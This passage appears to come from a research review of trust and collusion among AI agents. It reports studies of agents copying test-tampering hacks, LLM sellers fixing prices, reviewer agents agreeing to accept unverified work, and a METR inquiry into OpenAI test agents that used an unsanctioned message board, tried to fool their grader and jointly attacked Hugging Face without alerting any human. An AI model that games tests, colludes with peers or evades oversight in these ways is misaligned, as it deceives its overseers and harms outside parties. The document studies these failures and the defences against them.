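These results can be reconciled with Vaid's, where a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat and a third of the workers cheated anyway, because the reviewers had different jobs. In Hu and colleagues' theory, a rejected hack never reaches the next agent. In Vaid's experiment, it stayed in the shared record marked "rejected", so workers knew it wasn't allowed but could still see how to do it. The obvious remedy is to remove rejected cheats from the record, which Vaid lists as still to be tested. Hu and colleagues have shown that this should work in theory and that reviewers can keep hacks out of the delivered work, but they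 did not run a chain of agents with a reviewer at each step.

Vaid also recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. This addresses the cause more directly than review does, because it stops the system from approving cheats.

### Why the models rank differently

Two studies gave opposite results on whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models better resist bad examples. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually copied. In Hu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied in up to 85% of submissions, while GPT-5.5 copied in fewer than 1% at its first attempt.

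The studies tested different model versions, which differ a good deal. With the same source and the same ten examples, copying fell from 85% for Opus 4.7 to 17% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 may continue that improvement, but nobody has tested it in Hu and colleagues' setting.

The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule and an approved alternative to breaking it, while Hu and colleagues' agents had neither. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the source of Vaid's faulty problems, showed that instructions can greatly affect how often a model working alone cheats. All its instructions forbade changing the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of problems under loose wording, but on only 1% when the instructions also told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On a harder set, an option to flag the problem for a human and stop cut GPT-5's cheating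 from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

A rule and an exit could therefore explain much of Opus 5.5's perfect score, although the older Opus 4.1's weak response gives reason to doubt this. They cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Luna had the same rule and exit and copied accepted cheats almost every time.

The two studies also gave agents feedback at different times. Vaid's agents could run the tests while they worked, so they usually knew that honest code was failing before they submitted anything. Hu and colleagues' agents made their first attempt without feedback. After a failure, GPT-5.5's rate of copying from the Qwen source rose from almost zero to about 25%, and Opus 5's rose from 17% to 44%. Most of Opus 4.7's hacks passed at once and ended the task, leaving only problems it had not successfully hacked at first, so its apparent improvement after failure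 is misleading. The rates after failure also vary widely between runs.

The temptation to cheat also differed between the two studies. The tests in Vaid's problems were wrong, so an agent might think that satisfying them did little harm or was what it was meant to do, whereas an agent that hacked the correct tests in Hu and colleagues' problems had usually failed to solve the problem. A model could find one kind of cheating easier to excuse than the other. Hu and colleagues also counted only three kinds of exploit, so GPT-5.5's low rate does not rule out cheating by other means.

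Okamoto and colleagues give a reason to expect such disagreements. Under identical conditions, their twelve models had compliance rates ranging from 43.5% to 89.5%, and they responded to different pressures. Some followed the regulation however it was worded, while others needed a direct command or a large fine. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of training predicted which models would comply.

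A principal choosing a model can therefore learn little from a ranking made under other instructions. The simplest way to resolve the disagreement would be to run the same models through both designs, with and without the rule, the exit and the feedback. All 84 of Opus 5.5's reports under Vaid's instructions were honest, so its true rate of cheating under those instructions is unlikely to exceed about 4%. Until someone runs that comparison, this result is much weaker evidence about the same model in a team whose instructions mention only that past solutions passed.

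## Experiments on collusion

Collusion requires at least two agents, each of which gains from what the other does. It differs from copying a teammate's cheat, which an agent can do without needing anything from the teammate. Although collusion harms third parties, in its classic form it depends on the same conditions as trust in a repeated game: the partners expect to meet again, they remember what happened, and each is confident enough of the other to pass up a short-term gain.

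A market with two sellers of similar products illustrates this. Economists often simulate such a market with a formula that divides potential buyers into those who buy each product and those who buy neither. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives the usual settings, with a cost of 1 per unit. Those settings imply the following averages per potential buyer in each round.

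| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 each | 0.715 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.337 each | 0.327 |
| One charges 1.93, the other 1.66 | 0.200 and 0.412 | 0.458 |

When both sellers charge the competitive price, 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, 1.93, gives the sellers the highest combined profit. The buyers' benefit is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

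A seller that charges 1.93 takes a risk, because its rival can earn more by undercutting it. The rival is trustworthy toward the seller if it keeps its own price high anyway. If a single undercut permanently restored the competitive price, high prices would be stable at any discount factor above about 0.4, by the same reasoning that gave 0.5 for the trustee in the running example.

High prices earn the sellers about 0.23 more in total and leave the buyers about 0.39 worse off. Buyers are better off when the sellers can't trust each other, because betrayal raises the buyers' benefit from 0.327 to 0.458. In the trust game, betrayal only moves money from the trustor to the trustee.

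### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices. In the standard version, two programs each pick one of 15 prices every round and see only the two prices from the round before, which makes 225 possible situations. The programs had no instructions to collude, could not communicate, and knew nothing about the market at the start. They learned to charge somewhat less than the monopoly price and much more than the competitive one. The effect was weaker but still present in markets with three or four sellers.

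Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who uses "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. High prices alone do not prove collusion in this sense, because a program may also charge too much when it has not yet learned how to earn more. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak simulated programs that learned to restrict their output, which raises prices. Programs without memory or concern for the future restricted output more than the others, although they could not punish anyone.

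To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues let prices settle and then forced one program to undercut its rival for one round. The rival lowered its price too, and both prices then rose gradually to their old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. The Q-learning trustors in the repeated trust game had learned a similar response to betrayal.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than eleven years. It is also debatable whether the programs colluded in the sense of breaking a rule, since competition law typically targets explicit agreements and the programs made none.

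### Whether the programs really punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same reaction to a forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both sellers went back to their earlier prices. They then switched off the learning and examined what the trained programs would do in every situation.

With learning off, each program's next price depends only on the last two prices, so a pair follows a fixed path from any starting point until its prices start to repeat. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices. Such a pair returns to high prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that either program was enforcing anything.

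The programs also reacted to a forced price increase much as they did to a cut. When the researchers raised one seller's price to the monopoly level, the rival lowered its own price in 960 pairs before both sellers returned to their usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a genuine punishment rule could respond to any departure from the usual prices, including an increase.

Their evidence about profit is harder to rebut. In 92% of pairs, a single undercut lost money, as it should if punishment works. But a seller can undercut more than once. The researchers calculated the most profitable series of prices against each partner's fixed behaviour, and it raised the deviating seller's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because neither program in a pair had tried this more profitable series.

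Other findings support this explanation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how high prices lock in once the programs stop experimenting. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude. Simpler learning programs that cannot punish have also reached high prices.

Some evidence still supports the original interpretation. Calvano's group later pointed out that the high prices depend on the discount factor, as expected if the programs weigh a future punishment against an immediate gain. Calvano and colleagues also reported that in about half of their sessions, neither program could gain by deviating from the settled prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, but in all but one of their own pairs, at least one program could gain by deviating. They trained for a fixed 2 million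 rounds with regular restarts, while Calvano and colleagues trained until play became stable. This difference may explain part of the gap.

The dispute matters little to buyers, who pay the higher price either way, but it matters more to a regulator trying to bring prices down. If the programs keep prices high by threatening to retaliate against price cuts, the regulator has to weaken those threats. If they have merely not found a profitable price cut, more experimentation could be enough.

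Changing partners also disrupts collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Programs scored 0.67 with the partner they had trained with and 0.13 with a new one. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched programs and let them keep learning. The programs' share of the extra profit possible from collusion fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered after tens of thousands more rounds.

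### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without being trained for the task. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer began this line of research in 2024. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that the models in their study charged more than the competitive price, and that innocuous phrases in the instructions changed how much more. It also cites a later study in which language models that supplied several products divided the market among themselves without being asked to, and another in which an instruction not to collude did not reliably prevent collusion, but an enforced rule worked.

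In August 2026, Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents all paid a wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

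The explicit agreements are clear evidence of collusion, though Anthropic does not say how often they formed. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not report how high they were, and competing sellers of identical goods also tend to charge the same. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same choice without coordinating. In Cahyono's small pilot auction, all five sellers asked the same price every hour in every session, yet in four of the five sessions trades took place at $86.68 to $90.50, close to or below the competitive price of $90.

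In a second pilot, Cahyono used the market and instructions of Fish and colleagues and had OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna play both sellers in five markets. The sellers' first prices were near the highest price shown to them and above the monopoly price. If agents without any history already charge that much, a high price later is weak evidence of what they learned from each other. Agents could also collude through messages hidden in ordinary text, which an overseer reading their conversation would miss.

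### Two reviewers and a rule they cannot satisfy

For the main experiment, Cahyono chose a game in which agents start out following the rule. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang had designed it earlier in 2026. In each episode, two agents each check a different piece of Python code for faults. Each agent then sends the other two messages of at most 200 characters each, and accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows agents to accept only after reading their partner's complete work log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so the rule always requires agents to reject.

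The reward favours accepting the partner's work, which is the forbidden verdict. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on the partner's work is right, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own work is right. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same game with a model whose work was correct 87% of the time. With such a partner, an agent earns an average of 8.7 points for accepting the work and 1.3 for rejecting it.

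At first the agents reject each other's work. After each episode, they learn whether their verdict was right, and it is usually wrong. They also write a private note about the episode, and in many of these notes they eventually loosen the rule. In Shi and colleagues' published runs, 98 of 100 agents running on one Qwen model wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log. Across ten models, pairs came to accept each other's work this way in 93.6% of runs.

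The principal is worse off because nobody has done the verification it asked for, but the harm is limited. Luo and colleagues' untrained agents accepted faulty work in 10.5% of their verdicts, while an agent that always obeyed would have rejected much good work.

### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

Cahyono treated collusion as established once both agents had accepted in two episodes. For each of three models, 15 pairs reached this point. Cahyono saved their histories and resumed each one under different conditions, so runs from the same history differ only in those conditions and by chance. The table gives the share of later episodes, usually four or five per run, in which both agents accepted.

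| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
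| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents needed a reward to start colluding, since pairs that never received one never colluded, but they could continue without it. After a notice that rewards had stopped, one Gemini agent wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted. The fall in GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 56% is less certain than it looks, because collusion declined in only 8 of its 15 histories.

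The penalty took away 10 points for every acceptance without the complete log. This cancelled the gain from accepting correct work and made accepting faulty work a net loss, so accepting without the log no longer earned more than rejecting. Even so, an unexplained penalty had no reliable effect. An audit message that named the violation worked well on GPT-6-Luna but only slightly on the other models. The agents had only four episodes to react, and they might have learned more in a longer run.

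Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, which satisfies the removal test. Deleting only part of the memory usually did not end it. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding without the record of past messages, but DeepSeek kept colluding almost unchanged whether it lost the messages, its private notes or the reasons it had given for its verdicts.

A smaller test on five GPT-6-Luna histories shows that continued collusion depended on agents remembering rewarded episodes. With the reward stopped, the agents could remember only their last five episodes. Collusion declined as the rewarded episodes left their memory, and by the fifth episode no agent accepted the other's work. With full memory, pairs still colluded in 72% of episodes. A run of unrewarded episodes in which both agents had accepted each other's work did not sustain collusion on its own, although one would expect it to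 if the pair had formed a self-supporting norm.

The effect of replacing one agent in a colluding pair depended on whether the reward continued. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. However, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one old member, while it developed in 4 of 15 Gemini pairs in which both agents were new. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. Using a different model for the newcomer did not prevent collusion.

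The newcomers' verdicts provide only limited evidence that the old member corrupts the new one. Gemini newcomers accepted 49% of the time alongside an old colluder and 22% alongside another newcomer. DeepSeek showed no difference, and the difference for GPT-6-Luna was small and inconsistent. Collusion can return faster when an old member remains simply because one agent has to learn to accept instead of two.

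The most effective change was making the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

A working channel may help less when agents must insist on the evidence themselves. In Cahyono's test, a script delivered the log of the faulty work. Luo and colleagues also ran a version that let agents send complete logs but left it to them to do so. Their untrained agents still accepted without the complete log in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35% ignoring formatting differences.

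Collusion may be less persistent in other tasks. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, collusion fell to 1 of 25 episodes once they were notified that the reward had stopped. Cahyono also selected pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and pairs that started later might stop more easily.

### A habit more than a pact

Each agent gets a higher payoff from accepting its partner's work, whatever the partner decides. Two agents can therefore keep accepting each other's work, as if returning favours, without either giving anything up for the other or having to trust the other to do the same.

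The agents' behaviour mostly fits this. An agent that returned favours would stop accepting once its partner began to reject, but Cahyono's remaining colluders usually kept accepting. The partner had some effect, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often when paired with a newcomer than with their old partner. Luo and colleagues found almost no such effect. Their untrained agent accepted without the log in 72.5% of verdicts when paired with another untrained agent, and in 69% when paired with one that had learned almost never to accept without it.

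Cahyono also gave GPT-6-Luna agents chances to be loyal to their partner at the principal's expense. In one test, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and an honest answer lost the partner 10 points. The colluding agents never lied in 60 answers. In another test, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked the agent to accept it as a return favour. Colluding agents accepted the wrong work in 2 of 27 cases. They had learned to ignore one rule without becoming more willing to deceive or to return favours in general.

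About a third of the Gemini pairs and a quarter of the DeepSeek pairs began with an explicit agreement to accept each other's work. These agreements outlasted the reward in every episode. But nearly all the collusion that began without an agreement also outlasted the reward, so the persistence does not show that the agents felt bound by a promise.

This helps to explain why the reviewers' behaviour persisted with new partners but the pricing programs' collusion did not. Raising a price is profitable only if the rival responds in the right way, so each pricing program adapts to one particular rival. A reviewer that has learned to accept a summary as sufficient evidence can do so with any partner.

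The contrast may therefore have more to do with the games than with the kind of learner. In Cahyono's pilot market, replacing a seller also disrupted collusion between language models. Where collusion had formed, both sellers stayed near the monopoly price in all 30 periods if neither was replaced, but in only 9 of 30 after one was. Buyers did not benefit, because the new sellers charged even more. By contrast, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which pricing programs that could remember only their own last price kept colluding with new partners.

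### Rewarding evidence instead of being right

Luo and colleagues tried to train the habit out of the reviewers. An obvious approach is to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and that accepting faulty work incurs an extra penalty λ. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log still does better to accept when

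λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, and 36 at p = 0.95, to make rejecting worthwhile. The penalty needed to stop agents approving work unseen is therefore larger when the agents are better at that work.

Their method, called PROVE, makes the reward depend on whether the log arrived.

| What the reviewer received | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
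| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

When the log is missing, an agent now does better to reject, however reliable its partner is. An agent that always rejects also does worse, because it never receives the reward for accepting verified work. A program compares the messages with the original text to check whether the log arrived, so neither agent's opinion affects the reward.

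The researchers used this reward to adjust the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, over 192 runs of six episodes each. The agents still saw the old points and the old messages saying their rejections were wrong. Each step received credit for the result it influenced. For example, the reward for a private note depended on the agent's verdict in the next episode. When an agent did its own work, those steps earned a reward if the work was correct. After four rounds of training, leaving out this reward for correct work reduced the share of tasks solved from 86.7% to 80.8%.

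On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. Agents solved about as many tasks as before. When the complete log arrived, they accepted about 92% of the time, the same as the untrained model, so they had not learned to reject everything. The results held when the researchers reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the message limit.

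Misleading feedback influenced trained agents less than untrained ones. After a message saying that a rejection was wrong, untrained agents wrote a note loosening the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for trained agents. After writing such a note, untrained agents accepted in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for trained agents.

The training also worked when a trained reviewer was paired with an untrained one. The trained reviewer accepted without the log in 8.5% of verdicts. Collusion in this game requires both members of a pair to accept, so a principal that controls only one of them can still benefit from training it. The untrained partner did not become more careful, which shows a limit to peer influence.

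The results come from one game, and the new sequences used the same three kinds of task as the training. Other models colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes, but they had not been trained on the game, so PROVE's 1% is not evidence that a mid-sized Qwen model is more trustworthy in general. Even in this game, when the complete log could be sent, the trained agents still accepted without it in 33% of verdicts, or 21% if formatting differences are ignored.

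PROVE also needs a rule that a program can check using evidence the agents cannot tamper with, such as "Approve code only after these tests pass". A rule that requires judgement, such as approving only well-argued reports, does not qualify. Price-fixing would be difficult to check this way, because a high price alone does not show whether the sellers coordinated.

The trained reviewers are more trustworthy toward their principal because Luo and colleagues specified the conduct they wanted and rewarded it. This trustworthiness did not emerge from the agents' experience with each other, which continued to push them toward the opposite conduct.

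## Observations of agents outside the laboratory

Pricing software already runs in real markets, where any collusion would cost customers money. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time since 2013, and software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study how stations' margins (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) changed when the stations adopted the software.

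### German petrol stations

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how stations set their prices. A summary by two of them, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), lists four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly its prices followed the cost of crude oil, and how strongly they followed the local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a change at that station. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available. The 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* used three signs and counted about 30%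 of stations as adopters, so the classification of some stations depends on the method.

Stations that buy such software may differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office may subsidise the software, and its decision should not depend on one station's circumstances. The method would still give misleading results if head offices changed their pricing strategy at the same time.

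Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode area. This suggests that better demand prediction does not fully explain the software's effect on margins, since it should help a lone station too. In markets with two stations, the 2021 draft found no change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%. Prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. The published article reports the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put the rise in margins at almost 40%, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by Ershov, gives 30%.

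According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes are consistent with the programs gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

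Other explanations remain possible. A faster reaction to rivals is one of the signs used to identify adopters, so the finding that adopters match cuts quickly results partly from the method, though the difference between their responses to cuts and increases does not. Stations in the same market may have bought the same product, and a supplier with data from all of them could coordinate their prices. Economists have also built models in which pricing programs raise prices without colluding. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands.

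The year's delay is also hard to interpret. A year of hourly price changes is fewer than 9,000 rounds, far fewer than the simulated programs of Calvano and colleagues needed to finish learning. However, commercial programs start with training on historical data.

If stations match every price cut immediately, they may not need to trust each other. A trustworthy rival gives up the short-term gain from undercutting, but immediate matching removes almost all of that gain. Germany introduced the reporting rule to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets pricing programs see every rival's price.

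Friberg, in *Pricing Algorithms*, had better information on adoption because he knew which algorithm each Swedish station used and when. Only a few stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed their prices much more often, and their margins were somewhat lower on average. Because so few stations adopted AI, most of those that did probably faced rivals without it, so their lower margins do not contradict the German finding that margins rose only where all rivals adopted.

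### Agents that cheated together

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant them to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Although the agents were taking a test, nobody had designed it to study cooperation, and the attack affected real outsiders.

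ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve by the permitted method. Many agents given such tasks looked for ways to fool the grading program instead. METR used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
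| Learn about the grading program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack in their own task | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly trying to learn about the grading program, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. The agents believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers the agents had already worked out would have passed.

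Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. Grading began only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so it could not use anything it learned from its own grading. But it could leave behind a script that would report to the board when the grader ran. The agent gained nothing from this and risked failing its task if the script malfunctioned. In other experiments, agents agreed to disable a program they needed for their own task. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left.

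An agent named KAM1196A promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep the promise, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Keeping a promise when breaking it would benefit the agent fits this report's definition of trustworthiness.

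In many of these cases, though, the agents thought they had little to lose. KAM1196A and several other volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer obtained in a forbidden way. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that invented the reporting scripts removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Volunteers that expect to fail anyway are weak evidence of what agents would give up if they still expected to succeed.

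The agents' everyday conduct is better evidence of good faith. They usually shared what they found even when it did not help with their own task, and METR noticed no free-riding. They also developed rules for shared work, such as asking others to hold off on changing something or giving them time to veto a plan. In one team, an agent waited for the absent owner of a shared file, checked how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and then took over. The owner later thanked it. But the rules did not always work. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead.

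### Loyalty to the group and harm to outsiders

The same agents showed much less concern for outsiders. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some thought it was not their job, some saw no easy way, and some raised the problem on the board instead. The agents in Vaid's experiments could stop and report a faulty test, but these agents had no obvious way to report a problem.

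One agent, however, judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data. A third vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the second agent complied. The group's veto rule therefore protected an outsider, even though the agent that used it had probably joined the attack.

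A rival explanation is that the agents did not need to trust each other. About 95% of them ran on a single unreleased OpenAI model, and copies with the same aim have little to gain by betraying each other. A general way to fool the grader would have helped them all. They also understood one another's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they shared a model and had similar tasks. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

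Sharing a model does not fully explain the cooperation, since copies of one Claude model sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment when their assignments conflicted. OpenAI's agents also had separate tasks and scores, and some had to be persuaded to risk their own scores. They also took precautions against one another: after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could verify the sender. Most likely, the agents' aims overlapped enough that most of the work required little trust, but more was needed when an agent had to give up its own chances of success.

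The removal test gives a mixed result. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, yet new agents with no memory of it had built another by 8 July, so their tendency to seek each other out did not depend on what they read on the old board. It may still have come from contact with peers during training, where agents had used unsanctioned boards since May. To find out, researchers would need a copy of the model trained without such contact. But some of the board's customs clearly spread from agent to agent. At least one agent copied the idea of a personal mailbox from another, and a later group adopted message signing after finding the board.

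The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The number of agents on the board comes from a simple text search and is more reliable than the accounts of their loyalty.

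### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and the site gives them a reputation score called karma. Its homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), listed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That averages about half a post and four comments per agent, so most agents can't have had many repeated interactions with each other.

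*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looked for reciprocity in repeated exchanges and in conversations that went beyond a single reply. It found that agents responded quickly but rarely in depth, and that much of the text was templated or duplicated. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, also found limited emotional reciprocity and little dialogue. But the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them even outside those communities.

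These findings are about conversation more than trust. An agent that ignores a comment betrays nobody, because the commenter risked almost nothing by writing it. Karma is also a poor guide to trustworthiness because it reflects other agents' approval, not whether an agent keeps its promises. Some agents may just be collecting it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists an account that describes itself as "speedrunning Moltbook karma" among the best-connected. Norm enforcement is more relevant to trust, but a group can enforce any norm. The berry-foraging learners, for example, punished violations of a pointless rule.

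It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society in which no human users interact, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) more cautiously describes agents that "may operate autonomously". Human operators can tell their agents what to post. Several of the best-connected accounts promoted a culture magazine, cryptocurrency tokens or a tipping service, which suggests people were using them for their own purposes. People may also have been able to take over accounts directly. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of access keys.

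*MoltNet* reports that agents' behaviour only weakly matched their declared personas, which suggests that operators did not control everything. However, operators can give agents instructions that do not appear in their public profiles. If agents in one community behave alike, they may have learned from each other, but they may also run on the same model or have similar instructions. Researchers could separate these causes by placing identical agents in different communities and checking whether their behaviour diverges.

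### Conduct that nobody records

People usually notice agents' behaviour only when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Such a log would leave out cases in which agents could have betrayed someone and did not, so researchers could not use it to calculate how often agents cheat when they have the opportunity.

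The message-board investigation has the same gap. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it shared by searching for traces of the board, so an agent that recognised its task as impossible and stopped would not appear among those. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, but nobody knows how many of the others had a chance to join.

The petrol-station study largely avoids this problem because German stations must report every price change, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, and stations without the software provide a comparison group. Few other settings have such records. When one agent reviews another's work inside a company and finds nothing wrong, outsiders are unlikely to hear about it. A company could learn more by examining a random sample of its agents' ordinary work, including cases where an agent could have gained by cheating, and comparing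 agents that can see their peers' work with agents that cannot.
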